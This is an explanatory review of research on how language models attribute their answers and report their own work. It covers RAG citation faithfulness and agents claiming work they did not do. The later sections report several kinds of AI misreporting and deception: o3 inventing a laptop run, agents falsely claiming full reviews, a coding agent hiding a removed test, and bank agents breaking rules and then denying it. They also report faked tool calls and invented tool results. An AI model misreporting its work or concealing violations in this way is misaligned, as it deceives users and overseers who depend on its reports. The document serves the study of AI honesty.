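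Fewer cases qualified for the comparison that kept the document the same. To qualify, a model had to give the expected answer and the expected source report under both instructions, with false documents and with irrelevant ones. OLMo-3-7B did this for only 48% of facts and Qwen3-8B for 78%. Some of the failures were presumably unexpected answers rather than incorrect reports. The main experiments used conversations of fewer than 300 tokens. They also used a single wording of the source question, and other wordings might give different results.

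### Reading the source from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to detect the source of an answer without asking the model. Brink and colleagues' classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, did this with scores of up to 0.96. To train it, they needed answers whose source was certain. If a model could recall a name, they removed the name from a Wikipedia passage so that the model had to use memory. If it could not, they left the name in for the model to read. Classifiers trained only on the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording carried some information about the source, but far too little to explain the result. The classifier trained on internal activity also identified the source correctly at least 92% of the time on two sets of questions that were not used in training.

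They then tested whether the classifier relied on shortcuts. When they added unrelated passages to facts that a model knew, the classifier attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting the presence of a passage. It did worse, scoring 0.72, when an unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer. When both the passage and memory could have supplied the answer, it attributed 87% of answers to the passage. This last figure concerns the same uncertain case as the document that correctly named Paris, but the experiment had no independent way to check it.

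The source of an answer was also related to whether it was right. Using an irrelevant passage when the question called for memory made errors up to about 70% more likely, and using memory when the question called for the passage made them about 30% more likely.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, consider a model that has already seen the document in training. Such a model could produce the same text by reading or by remembering, and the output alone is not enough to tell which it did. The researchers compared the internal activity of nine models with and without a passage in context to try to distinguish passages the models had probably seen in training from ones they had not. Their method scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored at most 0.60.

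The researchers say their method cannot prove where any single answer came from. I also doubt their labels, which count Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. The models came out years later and had probably trained on many of the newer passages too, so the method may partly detect how old a passage is.

Output probabilities generally seem to be a poor guide to where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, a study of citations that misstate an answer's source, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that the probabilities a model gives its words while the document is in context contain no usable information about the source. This does not conflict with the results of Brink and colleagues, who read the activity inside the model rather than its output probabilities.

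Even when a classifier can read something from a model's internal activity, the model may be unable to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave models nine short sentences, disturbed their internal activity at one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple classifier picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

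The 89.6% figure was for disturbances to the first layer. When the researchers disturbed a layer slightly further up, the model was right only 37.7% of the time. The classifier could find the disturbed sentence 37% of the time even when the model was untrained and its weights were random, so a network needs no special ability to carry this information. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at such a task by reporting an easily readable signal, without broad access to its own workings. The same caution applies to the source trace, because simple directions in the cache were enough to capture it.

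### Telling its own words from the user's

A model may also need to distinguish information the user gave it from information in its own earlier replies. If it confuses the two, it may treat its own mistake as something the user told it. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the corresponding human ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families on a word-pair task much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave their volunteers. The model was given either a complete pair, and had to copy the second word, or a single word, and had to add one of its own. Later, it had to report whether the second word was supplied or its own.

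When asked straight away, all six models recognised their own words 100% of the time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 50% to 100%. The best predictor of a mistake was that the model had written a different word from the one supplied, which made it partly true to call the word its own. But in one version of the test, the smallest Gemma model did barely better than chance even on words it had copied correctly.

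In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before they were asked about sources. They now correctly identified only 38% of their own words, compared with 76% of supplied ones. Much of this gap came from a tendency to answer "supplied", which Garrison's volunteers also showed. Averaged over both kinds of word, the models were right 57% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

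In other runs, the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right. Accuracy was then about 57% for both kinds of word, so feedback removed the tendency to answer "supplied" but left average accuracy almost unchanged. These averages imply that when a model said a word was its own, the likelihood ratio in favour of that being true was about 1.6 without feedback and 1.3 with it.

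The models differed more than the averages suggest. With 10 pairs and no feedback, most could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did as well as a judge who has no preference for either answer and is right about 84% of the time. Feedback raised this to about 87%. Feedback made the smallest Gemma model worse, and it began to give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

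The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. After the delay, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong answers. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. With feedback, Llama 3.3 became more accurate, but it was less confident overall when it was right than when it was wrong, largely because it was more confident about one kind of word than the other.

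It is unclear why the models did so badly after the delay, since the earlier part of the conversation should still have been in their context. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default setting, so a conversation that exceeded it could have lost its beginning. The models may also have struggled to find the right pair among many similar ones. Afendulev and colleagues avoided both problems by asking about a single answer immediately after the model gave it. Waiting until the end of a long conversation to ask where a figure came from is more like the delayed test, and neither study shows whether the trace left by the original answer would still determine the model's report.

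## Citations attached to answers that came from memory

Many chatbots and search tools now cite sources without being asked. Most of them use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search program picks passages from a collection such as Wikipedia or the web and adds them to the model's context. The model then writes an answer, putting the number of a passage after each statement. These citations are part of the answer, whereas the source reports that Afendulev and colleagues studied were replies to a later question.

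### Support and provenance

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim. They call it faithful only if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One retrieved passage states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first passage, citing that passage is faithful. If it answered from memory and then found that the passage agreed, the same citation is correct but unfaithful, though it looks identical to the reader. Choosing a citation after the answer is fixed is called post-rationalisation. It can also produce a wrong citation, if the model picks the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin".

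A reliable passage naming Berlin as Germany's capital is evidence for that claim wherever the model got the claim, and if the model answered from memory, two partly separate sources agree. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their case when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. The danger is selective citation. If four passages contradict the model's memory and one agrees with it, a model that cites only the one that agrees hides the disagreement from the reader.

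### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for answering from retrieved passages. They had it answer real users' questions from Wikipedia passages, copied a few words of each answer into a passage that did not support it, and asked again. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage alongside two it had cited before.

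When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated question, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier judged the passage relevant but not cited it. The model both repeated the statement and cited the altered passage in 273 (39%) of all 702 attempts with relevant passages.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and allowed only one citation per sentence. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of statements on the same set of questions, and for 2.9% to 14.8% on three other sets. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same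 answer but cited that summary instead. Part of the difference between the two models is probably that Command-R+ cited about three passages per statement, so it could add an altered passage without dropping a good one.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited noticeably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on the citations.

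These tests show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. But the answers may not have come from memory, because the model may have taken Carl Weathers's name from one of the good passages. Khan and Bhuyan add that an altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction.

### How one model decides to cite

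van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They asked it for the capital of Uganda after giving it either the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or an irrelevant one, and told it to cite the document only if it used it. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other and measured how strongly it preferred to begin a citation rather than end the sentence.

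The question had the same wording in both runs, yet copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Apparently the model detects that a name in the question has already appeared in the document. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, we would expect the activity at the answer to matter a great deal, but that activity was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names when deciding whether to cite, and may make that decision in parallel with answering.

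The researchers could also change the citations while leaving most answers unchanged. Strengthening the relevant components restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. This supports the idea that answering and citing are separate processes, but the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the two may overlap. A matching name is also often a reasonable cue, since a passage that mentions Uganda is more likely than most to have supplied a fact about it.

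### Changing a value in every passage

Abbas and colleagues measured more directly whether answers came from memory, using a method they call value substitution. A model first answers a question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then pick a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model now gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original number, it must have relied on memory, because no passage still contains that number. The researchers exclude questions that contain the original number and answers that give neither number.

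For example, when the passages were changed to date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct answer, 1037, but wrongly cited two of the altered passages as its source. When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model gave the false answer 29 June 1967 and accurately cited two passages as its source.

The researchers asked each of six models 800 factual questions. In the table, a "memory claim" is an answer that repeated the original value, and a "passage claim" is one that gave the false value.

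| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 | 58 of 491 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 | 206 of 388 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 | 392 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 | 373 of 390 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 | 209 of 224 |
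| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 | 362 of 371 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, though the differences among the three largest could be due to chance. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory almost twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size.

Llama cited a passage for 94% of the claims it made from memory and 98% of the claims it took from the passages. A citation is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely when a claim came from the passages as when it came from memory. Of the 441 claims in Llama's citation counts, 70 (15.9%) came from memory. Of the 428 claims with a citation, 66 (15.4%) came from memory, so seeing a citation lowers the probability that a claim came from memory by half a percentage point.

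### What the rates depend on

These percentages come from passages that contradict the model's memory, and they rise as the contradiction gets larger. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4.6% of claims and Qwen2.5-14B for 8.5%. With their usual change of 18 to 40 years, the rates were the 8.2% and 13.3% in the table. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%.

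A model that rejects evidence of a nineteenth-century iPhone is showing good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept that their method partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, and think the smallest change comes closest to measuring provenance. Even the smallest change does not measure how often a model would answer from memory when the passages agree with it, as they usually do in ordinary use.

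Including four example answers in the prompt also raised the share of claims that Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, from 5.4% to 12.6%. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

An early version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" while the text below it gave 2029, and the method then counted the answer "2016" as coming from memory. Correcting this mistake lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of questions with lists as answers, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, which the researchers at first took for a stable finding.

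The mistake came to light when people checked the automatic labels and disagreed with 18 of 97. Fifteen of those disagreements involved a value that the researchers had failed to remove. After the correction, three new annotators each judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels. The majority verdict matched the label 82.8% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 74.8% to 81.4% of the time, so the labels are about as good as a person's judgement, though far from certain. In 18 of the 20 remaining disagreements with the labels, the annotators thought an answer came from memory, but it was labelled as coming from the passages. In most of these, the answer followed the passage but included an objection to it.

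### A model that objected to its source

Qwen2.5-14B often gave both the value in the passages and the value from its memory, and wrote that the source looked wrong. The researchers had not planned for this response. When they changed the date of the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model gave that year with two citations, wrote that the dates "seem unusually high", and suggested that the information might contain an error.

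This model objected in 140 answers, about a quarter of its total. Llama-3.1-8B objected five times, Qwen2.5-7B once, and the smaller models never. About four fifths of the objections concerned an ordinary year that the model could recognize as wrong only from what it knew, rather than an impossible date. It still objected in 43 answers when the researchers moved dates by no more than five years. The researchers wrote the list of phrases they used to detect objections after reading this model's answers, so they may have missed objections that other models worded differently.

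The table counts these answers as passage claims because they state the passage's value. Excluding them, 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims came from memory. These answers are more useful to a reader than ordinary citations because they show both what the passage contains and that the model remembers something else.

### Why checking for support did not help

The usual way to check citations automatically is to have a second model judge whether a passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues used their labelled answers to test whether this method could tell which claims came from memory and which came from a passage. Their main checker averaged 0.51 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance, and three other checkers did little better.

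They explain this by post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a check for support. This is a good argument about ordinary use. If the passages and the model's memory both give 1037, even a perfect check cannot show which one the answer came from.

But the argument does not explain this experiment's result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for memory claims contained the value in the claim, compared with 96.5% of those cited for passage claims. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers seem to have missed the mismatch, perhaps because the passages were still about the right subject. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in these checkers,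 and the case against support checks in general depends on the argument.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

A better test is to run the model with and without the passages and compare the probabilities it gives the disputed number. In an invented example, a model gives "1037" a probability of 95% with the passages. A probability of 90% without them would suggest that the model already knew the date, while 5% would mean it probably needed the passages. The 95% alone doesn't show where the answer came from, because it is the same in both cases.

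Abbas and colleagues measured how much the passages changed the model's uncertainty at that point, and this measure scored 0.79 on average. A similar comparison over the whole sentence scored lower, at about 0.7, because most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed fact. Removing one passage at a time scored about 0.61. If several passages contain the same date, removing one makes little difference even when the model took the date from it.

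The score of 0.79 is also higher than a working product would likely get, because the researchers told the method which number to examine. When the method had to consider every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A product could use this signal to mark doubtful citations, but memory claims are uncommon, so even a fairly good method would mark many sound citations by mistake. At best, 45 of every 100 marked citations belonged to memory claims, and the other 55 were wrongly marked. If missing a false citation is *c* times as bad as marking a sound one, marking is worthwhile only when the share of correct marks exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50%, which no model reached. If missing a false citation is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Marking then reduced the total harm from both errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B,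 but by less than 8% for each of the other five models.

The signal measures what a model knows, but a model may know a date and still take it from the passage. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of its claims. When it saw the altered passages, it gave the false value for 191 of those and the original value for the other 29.

### False citations for facts the model knows

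The same figures show that a false citation counts little against a model's knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could not produce the value unaided for 205 claims, of which 6 were memory claims. It could produce the value for 220 claims, of which 29 were memory claims. All 35 memory claims carried a citation, and none of the cited passages contained the value. In this experiment, an answer with a false source was about 4.5 times as likely when the model could recall the value as when it could not. Such an answer raises the probability that the model could recall the value from 52% to 83%.

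This ratio would not hold for false accounts in general. The experiment included only values that appeared in both the original passages and the model's answer, which excluded most values the model had made up. Producing a date once without help is also a weaker test of knowledge than giving it consistently when the question is reworded. Still, all six models produced the value unaided more often for memory claims than for passage claims. The model that dated the Seljuk Empire to 1037 and cited passages giving 1866 was wrong about its source, but that is no reason to think it did not know the date.

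Equally, an accurate citation is not evidence that the model knows the fact, since the passage may have supplied it.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as its source. Readers would then know to check the answer independently instead of assuming it came from a cited passage.

### Measurements on commercial systems

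Abbas and colleagues tested models from 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters, so the rates they found may not apply to current commercial systems. Newer studies cover such systems but measure something else.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected answers to 11,200 questions from ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. A small OpenAI model compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages and judged that 30.6% of the citing sentences did not faithfully reflect the page. The rate was 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model and 42.3% for GPT-5. Most citations were either fully supported or had no basis in the page.

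An unsupported citation is unfaithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, wherever the claim came from. The claim may have come from memory, another page or no particular source, and some of the supported citations may be post-rationalised. The researchers could also retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, and a page may differ from the extract the model saw.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that between less than 1% and 5% of the web addresses cited by the systems it covers came from the model's memory rather than from search results. These percentages cover only the source of the addresses, and a model can still attach an address from its search results to a claim it remembered.

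Value substitution could fill this gap, because it requires only giving a model altered passages and reading its answers. The method that compares predictions is harder to apply because closed commercial models do not expose the probabilities it needs. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models would rely on memory more often, but Qwen2.5-14B's answers also included objections to the sources far more often than the smaller models' answers. If still larger models follow this pattern, their answers may contradict the passages more often but also point out the contradictions.

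## Agents that report work they did not do

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which could not run code during the tests. In one conversation, the model gave a figure for how long a program took to run. When the user asked where the timing came from, it said it had run the program on its own laptop and gave the machine's specifications. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., 2025) reports 71 transcripts in which the model claimed to have used a laptop. The researchers had used another model to elicit such claims, so this number does not show how often ordinary users would have encountered them.

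When users challenged such a story, o3 tended to add to it. In another conversation, it gave a large number that it said was prime and claimed to have tested with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying it by hand. The user asked for the original number, and o3 replied that it had closed the program and lost the number.

The researchers proposed several explanations without choosing between them. Any model may make things up, go along with a user who seems to assume that it ran something, or learn to write whatever earns a high grade. But these causes do not explain why OpenAI's reasoning models claimed to have run code more often than its other models did. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage confident guessing, and a model may do better on some problems by imagining what a program would output. OpenAI also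 removed o3's earlier reasoning from its context before each new reply. When a user asked how it got a number, the model could no longer read the steps it had taken, so it had to produce an explanation that fitted the visible conversation.

### Lying or playing a part

The blogger thezvi called o3 a liar in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. Others thought that o3 was playing a human role. It told one user that it had spent a weekend on reading that it finished in 36 seconds. Nobody would believe this, and the model would gain nothing if somebody did, but a person given the same task might truthfully say it. A model that has learned to write from human text may fill in such details for the assistant it is portraying, as it does for a character in a story.

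The laptop example fits this reading less well, because a timing measured on a real machine is more useful to a user than a guess. A model trained with automated grading might claim to have done such work because graders rewarded the claim, whether or not a person would believe it.

Calling a statement a lie requires evidence that the speaker believes otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's answers under pressure with the beliefs it states without pressure. The larger models it tested were more accurate than the smaller ones but no more honest. One could test o3 the same way by asking it in a new conversation, without pressure, whether it owns a laptop. If it answered no, ignorance could not explain its earlier claim, but role-playing still could, since an actor who plays a doctor also knows that he isn't one.

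A more informative test would vary what the model gains by claiming work it did not do. If it makes these claims to win approval, it should make them more often when a measured figure would impress the user, and less often when the user can see a log. If it is playing the part of a human, it should make them about as often even when it gains nothing.

The text a model writes before its reply can also help show whether a false report came from confusion. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to convert a set of tests. The agent mentioned in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it then reported that it had converted the tests and left out the removal. Confusion is a poor explanation there, because the agent had written about the removal moments earlier. OpenAI hid o3's reasoning from users, so the laptop transcripts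 cannot settle the question in this way.

On either reading, the story about the laptop had nothing to do with how o3 got the timing. A reader judging whether to trust the timing can reject the story without deciding whether it was a lie.

### Reviews compared with the files opened

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file reader, by software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. This definition does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the finished work.

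The test suite, OverclaimBench, contains five review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a company's infrastructure, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and turn a software team's backlog into a plan. The material for each task ranged from 100 files to 519 documents. Even the largest set would have fitted in the context window of every commercial model, filling 76% of the smallest. The instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

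The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output, such as a search result. They also counted reading by subagents, which are helpers that an agent can start and assign work to. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files and classified the report as admitting the gap, leaving it out, or falsely claiming a full review.

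Each of twelve models was given each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The last column of the table counts every run that touched all the files as having claimed a full review, so the true share could be lower but not higher.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Gap left out | False claim of a full review | Most such claims that could be true |
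|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 of 100 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 of 100 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 of 100 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
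| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 of 100 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 of 100 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 of 100 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
| All | 366 of 1,140 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

Several of these models already have successors, for which the rates may not hold. Opus 5 has been followed by Opus 5.5, Fable 5 by Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the GPT-5.6 models by GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 4, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by V4.1-Flash.

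Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report, with 52.8% explicitly claiming a full review and another 27.5% not disclosing the gap. The remaining 19.6% disclosed it. For every model, more than half of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports. Grok-4.6's reports mostly omitted the gap, while Opus 5's either disclosed it or falsely claimed a full review.

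### What a claim of a full review is worth

There were 366 complete runs and 409 false claims of a full review. If the agent claimed a full review after every complete run, 366 of 775 such claims were true, or 47%. Without seeing the claim, a reader would put the chance that a run was complete at 32%. The claim is therefore weak evidence that the agent did the work, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9.

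In about 220 runs (19.3%), the agent read every line that the researchers could measure. Under the stricter standard that a full review means reading the files in full, as the false claims generally stated, at most 35% of the claims were true.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, about 1.8 times the 32.4% they missed in complete runs. They missed the most, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. So an admission doesn't indicate a better review, but it lets the reader know that someone still has to check the rest.

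An agent's report of a specific defect was far better evidence of what it had read than its claim of a full review. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to recognise it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of those lines were missing, a ratio of about 46. This ratio does not cover problems that agents reported by mistake. A false claim of a full review is therefore little reason to dismiss the defects an agent reports, but it is a reason to distrust any suggestion that nothing else is wrong, because that depends on the agent having looked everywhere.

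Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which the researchers present as a sign that delegation does not improve honesty. But the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. With subagents, up to 81% of claims of a full review could be true, compared with up to 55% without them. Most of that improvement came from agents completing more reviews, since the highest possible likelihood ratio for the claim rose only from about 1.7 to 2.0.

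These rates come from five tasks the researchers designed to be demanding, after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. The results show that overclaiming is common among capable agents on long, tedious reviews, but they are much weaker evidence about short tasks.

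### Reports from real projects

The evidence from everyday programming is milder but still troubling. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and compared each claim with the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 sessions from an overlapping source. The figures are compatible because most errors in reports are not severe. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10.

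Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims that agents conceded after a user objected. Few resembled o3's claim about a laptop, since only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or what a particular action had changed. In 235, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing much of it. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the request the user wanted updated had not changed. These samples contain only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, and users can notice a broken feature more easily than an invented step.

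Agents can also deny work that they did. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) ran four open models as customer service agents in 3,120 conversations at a simulated bank. In 0.1% of the conversations, an agent claimed to have completed an action it had not taken. But in 287 conversations an agent broke the bank's rules, and in 26.1% of these it then told the customer that it had not taken the prohibited action. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit for withdrawal, and when the customer asked for an exception, it said it could not cancel the loan because the limit had passed. Someone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had correctly refused.

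Huyut's scripted customers asked for an exception regardless of what the agent had done, which may have prompted the denial. Even so, the result is a reason not to believe every report that makes an agent look less successful. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents had to build or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An admission of unfinished work therefore seems more reliable than a claim of success, though 21 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten. This finding doesn't extend to an agent's statement that it refused to do something.

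### Why agents report work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. On easy tasks, a model that reports finishing the work has usually done it. On long tasks, the work becomes hard while reporting it stays easy, and a grader who sees only the report may prefer one that claims the whole task was done to one that admits a gap. A model might learn to exploit such graders. Or it might have trained only on tasks that it always finished, and so never have learned to report unfinished work.

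OverclaimBench does not test either explanation. The best support comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training evidently did not carry over well to long reviews, though it may still have helped, since an earlier model might have done worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another method, training models to report their own shortcuts.

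Some false reports have a more mechanical cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 older models that used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The models were supposed to write an action, wait for the software to run it, and write a final answer after seeing the result, but nothing made them stop after writing the action. If a model wrote the action and a final answer together, the software accepted the answer and ended the task without running the action. For example, a model asked about the weather in Mumbai could request the current temperature and then state one without having received the result.

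In one part of the study, the commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of those they wrote the action and answer together. Some of these answers were refusals or empty placeholders, not fabrications. By the strictest count, the share of runs with a fabricated result ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash among the commercial models, and reached 42.5% for one open model. The software made a large difference, as Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a more structured interface.

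These models predicted what the tool would return, as they predict any other text, and the software passed the prediction on as the tool's output. It is hard to see a motive in that. Some of the denials in Huyut's bank have a similar explanation. Denials were most common, at 41.3% of violations, when the model had to write its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several conversations, the model had already listed the cancellation when it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message.

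In a third kind of case, the agent does call the tool, but the tool returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as the balance of a fictional bank account. Every call failed. Some returned an error, and others reported success but supplied a value that was missing, out of date, cut off, scrambled or blacked out. With a typical set of instructions, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, which the researchers defined as presenting a value the model did not have or giving a false reason for withholding it.

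The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled the failure. It was zero when the tool returned an error and 45.3% when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. "Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these replies, because the definition includes repeating a scrambled value as if it were the balance. A user would notice a scrambled value at once but could mistake an invented balance of $4,182.30 for a real one.

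Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87% by instructing the model to begin its reply with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of the reply was honest more than 99% of the time. Since every tool in the test failed, the results do not show how often the model would write FAILED after a successful call, or how far anyone should trust an OK. They do suggest that many of the false reports came from instructions that gave the model no recognised way to indicate that it had nothing to report.

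The remedies differ because the causes do. Better software would have prevented most of Gurram's fabrications, and clearer error messages would have prevented most of those that Sethi and colleagues found. Neither would help much with the false claims in OverclaimBench, where the tools worked and agents could have admitted the gap, as they did in a fifth of the incomplete reports.

### What a log proves

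An agent's account of its actions is the easiest kind to check, because a complete log shows whether the agent opened a file. The programs that Smyth and colleagues tested store the activity of subagents separately, so the researchers had to collect those records first. Otherwise, they would have counted files as unread when a subagent had read them, and called true reports false. The software, rather than the agent, also has to write the log, because agents sometimes fake tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

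When a model reports an action it did not take, this is strong evidence against its answer only if the action was the only way it could have learned the fact. The balance of a private account is not in any model's training data, so a model that states the balance without a successful lookup is guessing. But a model that falsely claims to have looked up the capital of Australia probably knows it anyway. Similarly, the model that gave false citations for the Seljuk Empire had the date right and the source wrong.

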